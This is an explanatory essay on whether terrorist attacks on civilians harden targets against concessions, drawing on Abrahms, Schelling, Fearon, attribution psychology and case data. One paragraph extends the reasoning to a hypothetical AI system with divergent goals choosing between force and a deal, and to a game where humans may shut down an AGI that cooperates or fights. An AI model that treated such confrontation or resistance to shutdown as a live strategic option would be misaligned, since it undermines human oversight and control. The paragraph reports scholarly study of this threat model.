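# Violence as a signal of extreme aims: why attacks on civilians can unite the target, and whether the same would hold for a hostile AI system

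## What the argument says and the ideas it rests on

Armed groups that cannot defeat a government in battle sometimes kill its civilians, hoping to force concessions such as the withdrawal of an army or the surrender of territory. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether this works. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms 2006) argues that it almost never does, because the victims are civilians. According to the paper, people who see their fellow citizens killed conclude that the killers want to destroy their country, whatever the killers have asked for, and see no point in bargaining with them.

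The argument has four steps:

1. A group attacks civilians in order to win a concession.
2. The people and leaders of the target country infer from the deaths and the disruption that the group wants their society destroyed.
3. They close ranks, and they become less willing to make concessions (hardening, for short).
4. The group gets nothing, even if its demand was one that the target could have lived with.

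Any of these steps could fail. The public might believe the stated demands, or it might believe the worst of its attackers and still concede out of fear. The third step also combines hardening, which was Abrahms's main subject, with a rally effect, meaning a rise in support for leaders or institutions after an attack. The two may well occur together, but people can rally behind a leader who then negotiates.

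Abrahms's clearest example is the change in Russian opinion about Chechnya, a republic in the North Caucasus that declared independence in 1991. Russian troops invaded in December 1994, but most Russians opposed the war. They understood that the Chechens wanted their own state, and in 1996 the Russian government signed an agreement that came close to granting one. Then, in September 1999, bombs at three apartment buildings killed 229 civilians. Nobody has definitively established who planted them, but the Kremlin blamed Chechens and the public agreed. The Chechens were still demanding independence, but according to Abrahms, Russians now decided that the Chechens were out to ruin Russia, and a public that had wanted negotiations came to want war.

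Attacks on soldiers are supposed to work differently. In openDemocracy's *Insurgency vs. terrorism*, a short version for general readers, Abrahms says that a country whose troops are attacked sees the enemy as protesting against a policy. It can then weigh the policy's value against the losses it brings, and sometimes it drops the policy. So the claim concerns violence against civilians, not all violence. It rests on correspondent inference theory, from social psychology, which describes how observers infer an actor's purpose from the effects of an act.

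### Terrorism, limited aims and maximalist aims

Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), define terrorism as violence against civilians by non-state actors for political goals, and most writers in this debate use the word roughly this way. A state that bombs a city does not count. Abrahms also excludes groups that only want money or the release of prisoners, because he is asking whether terrorism changes policy.

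The definitions differ on attacks on soldiers. Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, counts any violence by a non-state organisation that aims to frighten an audience, whoever the victims are. The US State Department lists as terrorist any group that deliberately attacks noncombatants, even if it mostly fights an army. Abrahms divided the groups on that list by counting their attacks. He calls a group "civilian-centric" if it attacks civilian targets more often than military and diplomatic ones, and a guerrilla group otherwise. Pape therefore counts the 1983 suicide bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut as terrorism, while Abrahms credits the withdrawal that followed to a guerrilla group. Much of their disagreement comes from how they classify cases like this one.

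The other distinction is between limited and maximalist aims. Limited aims are demands that a target could meet and survive intact. Abrahms codes these as demands over territory, where a group wants to evict an occupying army or win land for national self-determination. The Tamil Tigers' campaign for a state in Sri Lanka is an example. Maximalist aims are demands over ideology, where a group wants to transform the target's political system, usually into a Marxist or an Islamist one, or to annihilate the country because of its values. About a fifth of the objectives in Abrahms's sample fit neither class. For example, two Greek groups wanted to break relations between Greece and the United States.

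By Kydd and Walter's count, 31 of the 42 organisations on the State Department's list sought regime change, and it takes no psychological theory to explain why a government won't negotiate its own abolition. The argument matters for the remaining groups, whose demands are limited but whose targets still treat them as mortal enemies. Sorting the groups is hard because the coding relies on their stated aims, and some have stated several. Abrahms mentions the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, a Palestinian group that has claimed at different times to want the destruction of Israel and to want only a state in the West Bank and Gaza. An Israeli who assumed the worst would have had some basis for it in the group's own statements.

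### Coercion as a threat and an assurance

To coerce someone is to use threats or harm to change what they do. The economist Thomas Schelling contrasted this with brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). A strong enough army can overrun a province without the enemy's cooperation. A coercer wants the other side to do something, and so has to give it a reason. Pain gives the victim a reason to comply only if the victim knows what the coercer wants and believes the harm will stop once the coercer has it.

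That second belief depends on an assurance, the coercer's spoken or unspoken promise to stop if the target complies. In *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book, Schelling gives the example "One more step and I shoot". This works as a threat only because it implies that the speaker will not shoot if the other person stands still. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling ran into this problem at home when he let one of his children sense that bad behaviour might make him angry, and another child would spoil the effect by pointing out, "Daddy's mad already."

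It is easier to assure a target that compliance will keep it safe when a threat is meant to deter than when it is meant to compel. Deterrence requires the target only to do nothing, and each quiet day confirms that doing nothing is safe. Compelling requires the target to take a positive step, such as a withdrawal, and Schelling saw two difficulties with this. The demand is open-ended, since "go back" does not specify how far. The coercer also cannot easily show in advance that a first concession will not invite a second demand, except through a long record of keeping its word. Nearly all terrorist campaigns for policy change try to compel, and the groups that run them seldom have such a record. Their assurances are therefore weak even before the target draws any conclusions about them from their choice of victims.

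Schelling also argued that coercion cannot work if the attacker wants the target's pain itself, because the two sides then have nothing to trade and will go on hurting each other. In the second step of Abrahms's argument, the target government believes that the attacker's goal is to kill its citizens, so it cannot see what it would gain from a concession.

### The bargaining range

Schelling put this in words, and James Fearon's model of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) lets us put numbers on it. Fearon asked why states fight when fighting harms both of them. In his example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they can't agree, they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each player (half of $100, minus $20), and neither should accept a split that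 gives them less. But every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both of them better off than a war would. These splits make up the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to continued conflict.

In general, if side A would win with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, then A's share in a mutually acceptable deal can lie anywhere between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. (This assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that neither of them enjoys gambling.)

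Fearon gives most weight to two explanations for why wars still happen. First, the sides may have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to bluff about it. If both players in the example feel certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 will satisfy both. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side can't be trusted to keep it later.

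### The view that terrorism pays

The scholars whom Abrahms was answering saw terrorism mainly as a way to solve the first of these problems. A government doubts that a small group can do it much harm, and the group attacks to prove that it can. Suppose an attack convinces the government in Fearon's game that war would cost it $40 rather than $20. War is now worth only $10 to the government, so it should prefer any split that leaves it at least $11. Before the attack, it would have held out for $31. The political scientist David Lake, adapting Fearon's model in 2002, argued along these lines that terrorism can win a group a better bargain by raising its capabilities relative to the target's.

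Kydd and Walter open their article with the sentence "Terrorism often works". They treat attacks as costly signals, acts that require too much sacrifice for a bluffer to imitate. They write that if al-Qaida had only announced on 10 September 2001 that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless the United States left Saudi Arabia, the threat might have caused some concern, but it would have had nothing like the effect of the attacks. They note that American troops did leave Saudi Arabia two years later.

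A group may attack civilians for reasons other than coercion. It may want to provoke a brutal response that drives people to support it, or to wreck a peace deal between moderates. In both cases the attackers want the target to harden, so Abrahms can count a campaign as a failure only if the group was really seeking a concession.

The best-known evidence for the view came from Pape, who collected every suicide attack he could find from 1980 to 2001, 188 in all. He grouped nearly all of them into 16 campaigns, of which 11 had ended. Six of those 11 coincided with a significant move by the target government towards the attackers' goals. By the same standards, he reported, military and economic coercion by states works less than a third of the time. Pape argued that a group too weak to conquer anything can only punish, and that an attacker who is ready to die shows that retaliation will not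 deter the next one. He also cited Ronald Reagan, who in his memoirs explained the American withdrawal from Lebanon by the risk of another suicide attack on the Marines.

In only one of the six successes did the attackers get everything they had demanded. In three they got part of the territory, in one they got negotiations, and in one Israel released a jailed leader. It is also hard to separate the effect of the attacks from other causes. In April 1994 Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, killed 15 Israelis in two bombings, and within days the Israeli parliament voted to withdraw from Gaza on terms it had been resisting. But Israel had already promised a withdrawal in the Oslo Accords of 1993, so the bombings may have changed only the date and the terms. Abrahms adds that ten of the eleven campaigns struck the same three countries, Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey. Pape himself called most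 of the gains small and potentially revocable, and he expected more ambitious campaigns to fail.

Abrahms has since called this approach the "strategic model". In *El terrorismo es eficaz en la teoría, pero no en la práctica* (2016), he traces it to Schelling and Fearon and suggests that political scientists, most of whom had studied states until September 2001, applied a ready-made theory to armed groups with very little evidence. He disputes that terrorism wins concessions, but does not deny that it wins attention, spreads fear and does economic damage.

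Abrahms's disagreement with the model can be shown by adding betrayal to the dollar game, a possibility that Fearon's version leaves out. War would still cost the government $40, so fighting is worth $10 to it. The group asks for $60. If the government pays and the group keeps its word, the government has $40 left. But if the group takes the money and then fights for the rest, the government can expect to end up $20 down (an even chance of $40, less the cost of the war). Paying is therefore better than fighting only if the government thinks the chance of betrayal is less than half. If it is sure of betrayal, it should not pay even one dollar, however much the war would cost. Attacks on civilians may raise both the cost of resisting and the expected chance of betrayal, and Abrahms claims that the second effect usually outweighs the first. He later called this the credibility paradox, because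 violence makes the group's threat more believable but also makes it harder to believe that the group will stop if it is paid.

On this account, the obstacle is a commitment problem. Abrahms also draws on an older idea from mediation research, that maximalist demands leave no bargaining range because a value or a faith cannot be divided. That idea looks weaker. Fearon doubted that many disputes are truly indivisible, since the parties can usually add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that a bargaining range exists even when the issue cannot be divided, and that the problem is commitment. The Russian case fits this reading, because after the bombings most Russians still liked the idea of trading land for peace but did not trust the Chechens to keep to such a deal.

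The difference matters in practice because trust can sometimes be rebuilt. Pape observed that groups tended to suspend their suicide campaigns after a concession and that their announced ceasefires usually held for some months, which gave the target some assurance. That assurance was sometimes limited. When Hamas paused its attacks in 1995, one of its leaders said the movement would never recognise Israel but that a truce might last "for days, months, or years".

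This reasoning doesn't require the attacker to be human, and people have begun to apply it to AI. Suppose a capable AI system has goals that differ from ours but are modest. If visible force would convince people that the system wants them gone, and so unite them against leaving it anything, the system has a reason to avoid force and look for a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) works through a bargaining model of such a conflict. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets up a simpler game, in which humans either trust an artificial general intelligence or move first to shut it down, and the system either cooperates or fights. Peace is stable in this game only if the system would lose by fighting. The humans in the game know whether it would, but real people would have to guess, largely from what the system had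 already done.

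## Why killing civilians can look like proof of extreme aims

People guess at each other's aims mostly from what others have done, and psychologists had a theory of how they do this long before anyone applied it to terrorism. Fritz Heider, who founded this line of research, described ordinary people in 1958 as "naïve psychologists" who look for motives because they need to predict what others will do next. He found that they tend to explain a person's actions by character, or disposition, and to overlook circumstances that may have pushed the person into them.

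Edward Jones and Keith Davis tried to explain how an observer infers a particular motive from a particular act, which Heider had not done. Their paper *From Acts to Dispositions* (1965) founded correspondent inference theory. They proposed that an observer looks at the act's effect and assumes that the actor wanted it. In an example of Jones's that Abrahms retells, a boy sees his mother close a door, and the room gets quieter, so he concludes that she wanted quiet. An inference is "correspondent" if the observer infers the motive directly from the effect in this way.

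The boy could easily be wrong, since his mother may have closed the door because she felt a draught. So the theory also needs to specify when observers will be confident in such a conclusion. Jones and Harris gave two conditions when they restated the theory in 1967. The actor must seem to have had a choice, and the act must have been unlikely beforehand, because not everyone would have done it. If a fire drill had required everyone to close their doors, the boy would have learned nothing about his mother. The 1965 version also included how unique the link is between the act and its effect. An observer can compare the act with the alternatives the actor passed up, and give most weight to effects that only the chosen act would have had. If drawing a curtain would have stopped the draught just as well, but only closing the door could shut out the noise, then the mother more likely wanted quiet.

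Jones and Harris tested the condition about choice. They had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro, supposedly by a classmate, and estimate the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (hostile to Castro) to 70 (favourable). According to a Carleton College teaching page, readers who believed the writers had chosen their side gave the pro-Castro writer an average of 59.6 and the anti-Castro writer 17.4. Other readers knew that an instructor had assigned the side, so they should have inferred nothing about the writer's opinion from the essay. They still gave the two writers averages of 44.1 and 22.9, a gap about half as large. Psychologists call this remaining gap the correspondence bias, and many later experiments have reproduced it.

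### Applying the theory to terrorism

Killing civilians meets both of Jones and Harris's conditions about as fully as an act can. Hardly anyone would do it, and the attackers appear to have chosen it freely. Abrahms lists the effects the target country sees: dead citizens, mass fear, a loss of confidence in the government's protection, a weaker economy and fewer civil liberties. Its people then reason like the boy in the example and conclude that the group wanted this damage. Because observers tend to overlook circumstances, they do not see the attack as a protest against an occupation or poverty.

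This account doesn't fully explain why the public infers a group's purpose from the civilian deaths rather than from a bombing's other effects, such as drawing attention to a cause and putting pressure on a government. Abrahms replies only that publics focus on the short-term consequences. The comparison with alternatives seems to give a better answer. Bombing an army base would also draw attention and put pressure on the government, so the civilian deaths are what distinguish an attack on civilians, and an observer should weigh them most heavily. This would also explain why, as Abrahms put it in openDemocracy, people take attacks on soldiers as a protest against policy.

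An observer who thinks a group is too weak to reach an army base has less reason to infer extreme aims from its attacks on civilians, since the group had no milder option. Abrahms doubts that weakness is often the reason for such attacks. He says the Chechens, al-Qaida and the Palestinians of the first intifada all began with military targets and turned to civilians as they grew stronger.

A simpler explanation is that the public never hears the demands. In ProSocial World's *Why Terrorists Are Misunderstood* (2023), Abrahms cites a study of how the *New York Times* and the London *Times* covered 158 terrorist incidents. Less than 10 per cent of the coverage in either paper dealt with the attackers' grievances, even superficially. Al-Qaida's leaders called the September 11 attacks a "message with no words", and such a message leaves people only the act to interpret. If this were the whole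 explanation, better publicity would solve the group's problem, but Abrahms thinks people would disbelieve the demands even after hearing them. He later ran experiments in which every respondent heard the demand.

Abrahms acknowledged in 2006 that the theory had done well in dozens of laboratory experiments, but that few people had applied it outside the laboratory, and fewer still to international relations. The experiments test how one person judges another, whereas after a terrorist attack a whole public judges an organisation whose leaders may disagree and whose cells may act on their own. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, warned that psychological findings should be applied to organisations only with great care. If the findings do apply to organisations, they should also apply to governments. Abrahms suggests that communities that lose civilians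 to counterterrorist operations will infer the state's motives from those deaths, whatever the state says its aims are.

### The credibility paradox

Abrahms applied the argument to bargaining theory in *The Credibility Paradox* (2013). The paradox is that violence makes a group's threats more credible but its promise to stop less credible. People who infer from the violence that the group's aims are extreme do not expect it to stop after a modest concession.

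Abrahms put this more cautiously than he had in 2006 when he commented on Joseph Young's discussion of his paper in *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?*. He wrote that a more credible threat "risks discrediting the promise", and only under certain conditions.

The psychological explanation also changed slightly. In the 2006 version, people infer what a group wants from the kind of damage it does, so harm to a society suggests a wish to destroy that society. In the 2013 version, they infer how extreme a group's ends are from how extreme its means are, which Abrahms named the Correspondence of Means and Ends bias. The newer version covers more cases because the suspected aim no longer has to resemble the damage. It also predicts that the effect will grow with the violence. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2013), *Cognitive Biases About Violence as a Negotiating Tactic*, cites earlier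 research in which governments became less likely to comply as civilian deaths rose.

But "extreme" can describe a group's aims or its lack of scruples. A group that kills bystanders to get a few prisoners released has shown that it doesn't care about the bystanders' lives, but it may not want their country destroyed. The target may still distrust the group's assurance, because people who will kill strangers over a small demand may well break a promise or come back with another demand. The target might therefore refuse to deal with the group even if it believes the group's aims are limited. Abrahms's theory doesn't separate these two judgements, and researchers testing it should ask people about each one.

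### Whether the inference is a mistake

Abrahms calls the inference a bias, and in the 2023 article he describes its result as a chronic misunderstanding. Calling it a bias implies that people would judge better without it. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, dispute this for the Castro experiment and others like it.

Their objection concerns the standard that psychologists used to judge the students, which held that assigned essays should have told readers nothing about the writers' views. That would be right only if an instruction completely determined what a student wrote. But when a researcher told students to write in favour of a controversial school policy, less than 70 per cent of them did. If some people refuse an assignment because they disagree with it, those who comply are a little more likely than average to agree with it,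 and a careful reader should take that into account.

Walker and colleagues put this into a simple model, in which the log odds of an act are the sum of a number for the person's disposition and a number for the pressure of the situation. Their example is a museum that asks visitors for donations. A visitor with a disposition of 1 donates 73 per cent of the time when nobody is looking. If a watchful attendant raises that to 92 per cent, the attendant's presence adds about 1.5 to the log odds. A donation made in front of the attendant is weaker evidence of generosity than one made alone, but it is still some evidence, because not everyone gives in to the pressure.

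Two earlier results support the model. In 1995 Michael Morris and Richard Larrick repeated the Castro experiment and also asked participants how likely a supporter or an opponent of Castro would be to write such an essay under instruction. Given those answers, the participants' conclusions about the writer were consistent with the rules of probability. George Quattrone found the opposite error in a 1982 experiment. People who already knew a person's disposition still overestimated how much the situation had influenced what the person did. A fixed tendency to blame character can't easily explain this error, but the model predicts it for people who are uncertain about both causes.

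Similar reasoning can defend a public that infers extreme aims from a terrorist attack it has just suffered. Many groups with serious grievances never bomb a market, so a group that does reveals something about itself. Its stated demands are weaker evidence, because any group can issue a moderate demand. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo describes a school of thought in international relations that applies this logic of costly signals to states' intentions.

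If Abrahms is right, killing civilians ruins a deal that a group with limited aims could otherwise have had. Such a group therefore has more reason to hold back than one that wants no deal. The more groups with limited aims hold back, the more reliably the public can infer extreme aims from attacks on civilians.

Publics may still misjudge their attackers. Morris and Larrick showed that people's conclusions fitted their own assumptions, but those assumptions might be wrong.

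### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the people of a target country think there is a 30 per cent chance that a group is maximalist and a 70 per cent chance that its aims are limited. They also think that a maximalist group would have an 80 per cent chance of killing civilians, and a group with limited aims a 20 per cent chance. Then the group kills civilians by bombing a market. Out of 100 such groups, 30 would be maximalist, and 24 of those would kill civilians. The other 70 would have limited aims, and 14 of those would kill civilians. So 24 of the 38 groups that killed civilians would be maximalist, and the public should now think there is a 63 per cent chance that it faces a maximalist group.

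Now suppose that the group demands a concession that would cost the target *d*, that continued conflict would cost it *c*, and that only a limited group would stop after getting the concession. If the target refuses, it pays *c*. If it concedes, it pays *d* for certain, and it pays *c* as well if the group turns out to be maximalist. With *p* as the probability of that, conceding costs *d* + *pc* on average. This is less than *c* as long as *p* is below 1 − *d*/*c*. Here are three cases in which *d* is 20:

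| | *p* | *c* (the cost of refusing) | 1 − *d*/*c* | Average cost of conceding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.30 | 40 | 0.50 | 32 | Concede |
| After the attack, if *c* stays the same | 0.63 | 40 | 0.50 | 45 | Refuse |
| After the attack, if *c* rises to 60 | 0.63 | 60 | 0.67 | 58 | Concede |

The second row illustrates Abrahms's argument with numbers. The attack changes only what the target believes, and that change leads the target to refuse rather than accept. In the third row, the attack also convinces the target that resisting will be much more painful, so the target concedes, but only by a narrow margin.

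The target will concede if *c*(1 − *p*) > *d*. The left side is the loss it expects to avoid by conceding, which is the loss from the conflict multiplied by the chance that conceding will end it. The attack cuts that chance from 70 per cent to 37 per cent, so the loss from the conflict has to rise from 40 to more than 54 before the target will concede, and past 76 before conceding looks as attractive as it did at the start. Violence makes concession less attractive whenever it reduces the chance that conceding will end the conflict by a larger factor than it increases the loss from the conflict.

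The group gains nothing from its attack even in the third row, because the target would have conceded anyway. An attack helps the group only if the target was refusing to concede because the conflict hurt it too little. If the conflict had cost only 25 at the start, the target would have conceded only if *p* was below 0.2, so it would have refused. An attack that raised the cost to 60 would then have changed its mind, despite the damage to trust. Pape, and Kydd and Walter, were thinking of targets like this, which don't yet take the group seriously. Abrahms's Russian public, which favoured a compromise until the bombings of 1999, looks more like the target in the table. The two sides of the debate may each be right about a different kind of target.

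In theory, further attacks make the problem worse for the group. A second attack as informative as the first would raise *p* to 87 per cent, and the target would then give in only if the conflict cost more than 157. But the target would probably learn less from each further attack, because a group with limited aims that has already taken to bombing is likely to do it again.

The result depends heavily on how likely people think a group with limited aims is to kill civilians. If they put the probability at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the attack raises *p* only to 36 per cent, and the target still concedes at the original cost of 40. If they put it at 0.05, *p* jumps to 87 per cent. This could introduce a bias, because people who overlook the pressures on armed groups will set the probability too low and may then reach the wrong conclusion even if the rest of their reasoning is sound.

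The example also leaves out how a concession could help a maximalist group. If a concession gives the group a base from which to attack, later fighting will be worse for the target, which strengthens the case for refusing. That case is weaker if the target can concede in small steps, because it can then see whether the group keeps its word before much is at stake.

### How an image of an enemy forms

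Real targets usually have an opinion of an enemy before it attacks them, and that opinion affects how they interpret the attack. Jervis argued in 1968 that political leaders tend to fit new information to the images they already hold, especially when the evidence is ambiguous or they feel sure of the image. He drew on an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some with the colours of the suits reversed. People took longer to recognise the trick cards, and some at first mistook them for normal ones. Once a person's first guess had been partly confirmed, it was very hard to change their mind. Jervis concluded that leaders, like these subjects, form an opinion too early and keep it too long.

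Correspondent inference means judging an actor by its acts, but Jervis described how existing beliefs about an actor also shape how people interpret those acts. A government that already considers a movement murderous will probably see a ceasefire as time to rearm, whereas one that trusts the movement's leaders may blame a bombing on a splinter group. An attack should therefore change opinions most among people who were unsure. In the example, it moves someone who started at 30 per cent to 63, but someone who started at 90 per cent only to 97. Even if the theory is correct, pollsters may find little change among the people who hate the attackers most.

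Unexpected attacks may do the most to make the attacker seem hostile. Citing Jones's research, Jervis (1988) observed in *War and Misperception* that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually conclude that they misjudged its motives, and seldom that they misjudged its situation. He also thought it worth investigating whether misjudging the situation is the more common cause of such surprises.

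Jervis was reluctant to call any of this irrational, because evidence about intentions is nearly always ambiguous and an adversary may be trying to deceive. He compared judging intentions to looking at a ball with one eye, when a golf ball close by and a basketball further off can make the same image on the retina. People who turned out to be right had not always been more open-minded. Winston Churchill was right about the Nazis, but he did not check whether each new German action fitted the appeasers' view better than his own.

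It is also hard to show after the fact that someone's judgement was wrong. As Jervis pointed out, if a person thinks something will happen nine times out of ten, the one time it doesn't happen doesn't refute them. The target in the table refuses when the chance that the group would break its word is 63 per cent. In more than a third of such cases, it will turn down a group that would have kept its word, without having made any error of reasoning.

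### Other reasons for refusing

In the example's terms, Abrahms attributes refusal to a rise in *p*. A target can also refuse without changing its mind about the attacker. With *p* still at 0.3 and *c* at 40, it will refuse any concession that costs it more than 28. A commenter on Young's post listed several ways an attack might change the other terms. For example, the attack could raise the cost of a concession or reveal information that makes it easier to hit back at the group.

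A government may fear that a concession to one group will encourage others. Suppose that conceding creates a one in four chance that a second group will start a campaign that also causes a loss of 40. The expected loss from conceding then rises by 10, from 20 to 30, and the government refuses. Jervis compares this motive to that of a chain store that sells at a loss to ruin a small competitor. The store loses more money than the competitor's business was worth, but it hopes to deter other competitors. The fear may be exaggerated. The United States said it was fighting in Vietnam to prevent a chain of further losses, but Jervis judged that the losses it feared did not follow from its defeat. A government with this motive should be just as stubborn after attacks on soldiers as after attacks on civilians. It should be more stubborn if several other groups are watching, and more willing to concede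 if it can do so in secret.

Anger is another possible reason. People may hate to reward someone who has killed their neighbours, or they may want to punish the killers whatever the consequences. The same reader proposed isolating this by looking at groups that show they could do harm and then hold back, such as in the 1995 threat to set off a radiological device in Moscow's Izmailovsky Park, which nobody carried out. A government that fears imitators should refuse concessions in such a case too. But if anger or Abrahms's inference is what stops concessions, a threat without victims should hurt the chances of a deal less.

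To separate anger from the inference that attackers have extreme aims, researchers would have to ask people what they think the attackers want. If people refuse to concede out of anger, they should refuse even when they believe that the demand is sincere and an outside power guarantees the peace, and they should support reprisals that make nobody safer. Changes over time may also help distinguish the two. Abrahms noticed that Russians became more open to reducing their country's role in Chechnya as time passed, as did Americans with their country's role in the Muslim world, and he wondered whether the link between an attack's effects and the aims people infer from them weakens. Anger would be expected to cool, but a belief about someone's aims has no reason to fade merely because time has passed. A long period without attacks would be evidence against the belief, though if Jervis is right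 about how images persist, it should fade slowly even then.

Leaders may also want the public to see the attackers as extremists. Jervis mentions the old idea that a government can unite a country with a quick, victorious war, and a politician who already wants a war will find it easier to win support if the enemy seems impossible to satisfy. After the 1999 bombings, Vladimir Putin began speaking of terrorists instead of Chechens. If leaders cause the public to see attackers as extremists, opinion should shift only after they speak, and most among their own supporters. People who read about an attack without any comment from politicians should change their views little. Private records would also help test this explanation, but Jervis warns that it is hard to separate what statesmen believed from what they wanted others to think they believed.

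Finally, the target may be right about its attackers' aims. Young points out that many groups that use terrorism have goals that are extreme by any standard, such as al-Qaida's goal of a global caliphate. He also counts the Tamil, Kurdish and Basque campaigns for a separate state as extreme, whereas Abrahms classes those demands as limited, so they disagree partly about what "extreme" means.

Even a demand over territory can be too large to accept. Paul Wilkinson, a scholar of terrorism, distinguished "corrigible" demands, which a government will at least debate, from "incorrigible" ones, which are too large to consider. In the example, a demand is incorrigible if *d* is greater than *c*, and the target should then refuse it even if it trusts the group completely. Abrahms accepts that the United States would never have fully met al-Qaida's demands, whatever Americans thought of its motives.

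Aims can also change. Abrahms concedes in a footnote that groups may adopt maximalist goals after winning limited ones, because violence tends to sustain itself and to distort the purposes of those who use it. A public might be wrong about what a group wants today and still be right not to trust it. Abrahms later argued, in a 2008 article quoted in Gwern's *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, that terrorist organisations seldom take opportunities to become nonviolent political parties. If that is true, targets have good reason to doubt that a concession will bring peace. Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, adds that two sides' goals may be reconcilable at some points in a conflict and not at others.

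If groups with extreme aims are the ones that choose to kill civilians, then attacks on civilians and failed negotiations will go together even if nobody misreads an attack. To rule this out, researchers need to compare groups that want the same thing but attack different targets, and to check whether the public already had a low opinion of a group's aims before the attack or formed it afterward. Abrahms tried to deal with this problem in his case studies by requiring that the attacker's aims not be maximalist. That requires knowing what the attackers really wanted, and Jervis doubted that anyone can always establish this about a state, even years later with all the archives open.

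## The record of armed groups that attacked civilians

If Abrahms is right, groups that mainly attack civilians should hardly ever win concessions, even when they ask for something their target could spare. In 2006 he tested this on the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He compared each group's stated objectives, 42 in all, with what it had achieved. On average, the groups had been active since 1978, so they had had plenty of time to succeed.

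He graded each outcome as a total success, a partial success, a limited success or no success. A total success meant that the group got everything it had asked for, and no success meant that it had made no visible progress. He counted total and partial successes as successes, and limited ones as neither successes nor failures. To make the test harder for his own thesis, he credited every success to terrorism, even where a peace process may have helped, and he did not mark a group down for provoking a response that set back its cause.

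Only three of the 42 objectives, or 7 per cent, counted as successes. Two belonged to Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, which drove out a multinational peacekeeping force in 1984 and the Israeli army in 2000. The third was a partial success for the Tamil Tigers, who controlled the northern and eastern coasts of Sri Lanka from 1990. If limited successes count too, the figure rises to 17 per cent. Abrahms compares this record with that of economic sanctions, which have a poor reputation but work 34 per cent of the time, according to the leading study of them.

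Groups did better when they wanted territory. They achieved three of eight territorial aims and none of 22 maximalist ones. (Abrahms's list contains 25 maximalist aims, and the figure of 22 seems to leave out three on which a group made limited progress.) But he found that a group's choice of targets predicted the outcome better than its aims did. All three successes went to guerrilla groups, and no civilian-centric group succeeded at anything. His 42 objectives divide up like this:

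| Type of aim | Groups that mainly attacked civilians | Groups that mainly attacked military and diplomatic targets |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 3 aims: no successes, 1 limited success | 5 aims: 3 successes |
| Maximalist | 18 aims: no successes, 2 limited successes | 7 aims: no successes, 1 limited success |
| Neither | 7 aims: no successes | 2 aims: no successes |
| All | 28 aims: no successes, 3 limited successes | 14 aims: 3 successes, 1 limited success |

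Most of this table has little bearing on Abrahms's theory, because small groups that take on states usually lose and few governments would meet a maximalist demand from anyone. Unlike simpler accounts, the theory predicts that a group with a limited aim will fail if it mainly kills civilians, though a similar group that fought soldiers might have succeeded. The argument therefore depends on the result in the top row.

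That row contains only eight aims. The Basque group ETA, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) and al-Qaida, which wanted the United States out of the Persian Gulf, each pursued a limited aim mainly by attacking civilians, and none succeeded. Groups that did not mainly attack civilians achieved three of their five limited aims. If the choice of target made no difference and the three successes were spread at random among the eight aims, all three would still be among those five 18 per cent of the time.

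The result also depends on how Abrahms classified the Tamil Tigers. Talibova and Wayne (2017), in *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, give them as an example of a group that concentrated on attacking the general public, in places such as trains and markets. Moving the Tigers to the civilian column would give that column one success in four and leave the other with two in four, both Hezbollah's. Counting limited successes would also narrow the gap, because al-Qaida had one.

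The State Department's list is also a doubtful sample. Abrahms used it again in a later book, which Wirtz, Crenshaw and Cronin (2021) reviewed in *Forum 27 (2021) on Max Abrahms. Rules for Rebels*. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of how terrorist campaigns end, points out that the department uses the list to impose sanctions, so it includes only foreign groups that threaten the United States or its citizens. The sample also leaves out any movement that had won and disbanded before 2001. The Irgun, a Zionist militia that fought British rule in Palestine, may be one such movement, although Abrahms argues that it did not really wage a terrorist campaign, and Cronin agrees.

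### Larger samples and closer comparisons

Researchers who looked at more groups found even lower success rates. Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that 4 per cent of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006 had obtained their demands. Cronin's count came to less than 5 per cent. Abrahms now allows for some exceptions, writing in Political Violence at a Glance's *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (2015) that hardly any groups have won their demands by attacking civilians.

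Such rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often comparable groups win when they leave civilians alone. *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (Abrahms, 2012) compares campaigns against civilians with campaigns against military targets, using data on 125 violent campaigns by non-state groups. Governments were significantly less likely to make concessions to the campaigns against civilians, after controlling for the group's capability, the target country's capability and the nature of the demands.

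This is much better evidence than eight aims can provide. Still, researchers can control only for what someone has measured. They can count a group's members, but they can't easily tell how close it is to collapse or how little its leaders would privately settle for.

Virginia Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) compared rebels who used terrorism in civil wars with rebels who did not. Those who used terrorism usually failed to win, and this held after she allowed for other influences on the outcome. But their wars lasted longer, and so did their groups. Terrorism might therefore be a sensible choice for a leader who cares most about keeping the organisation alive.

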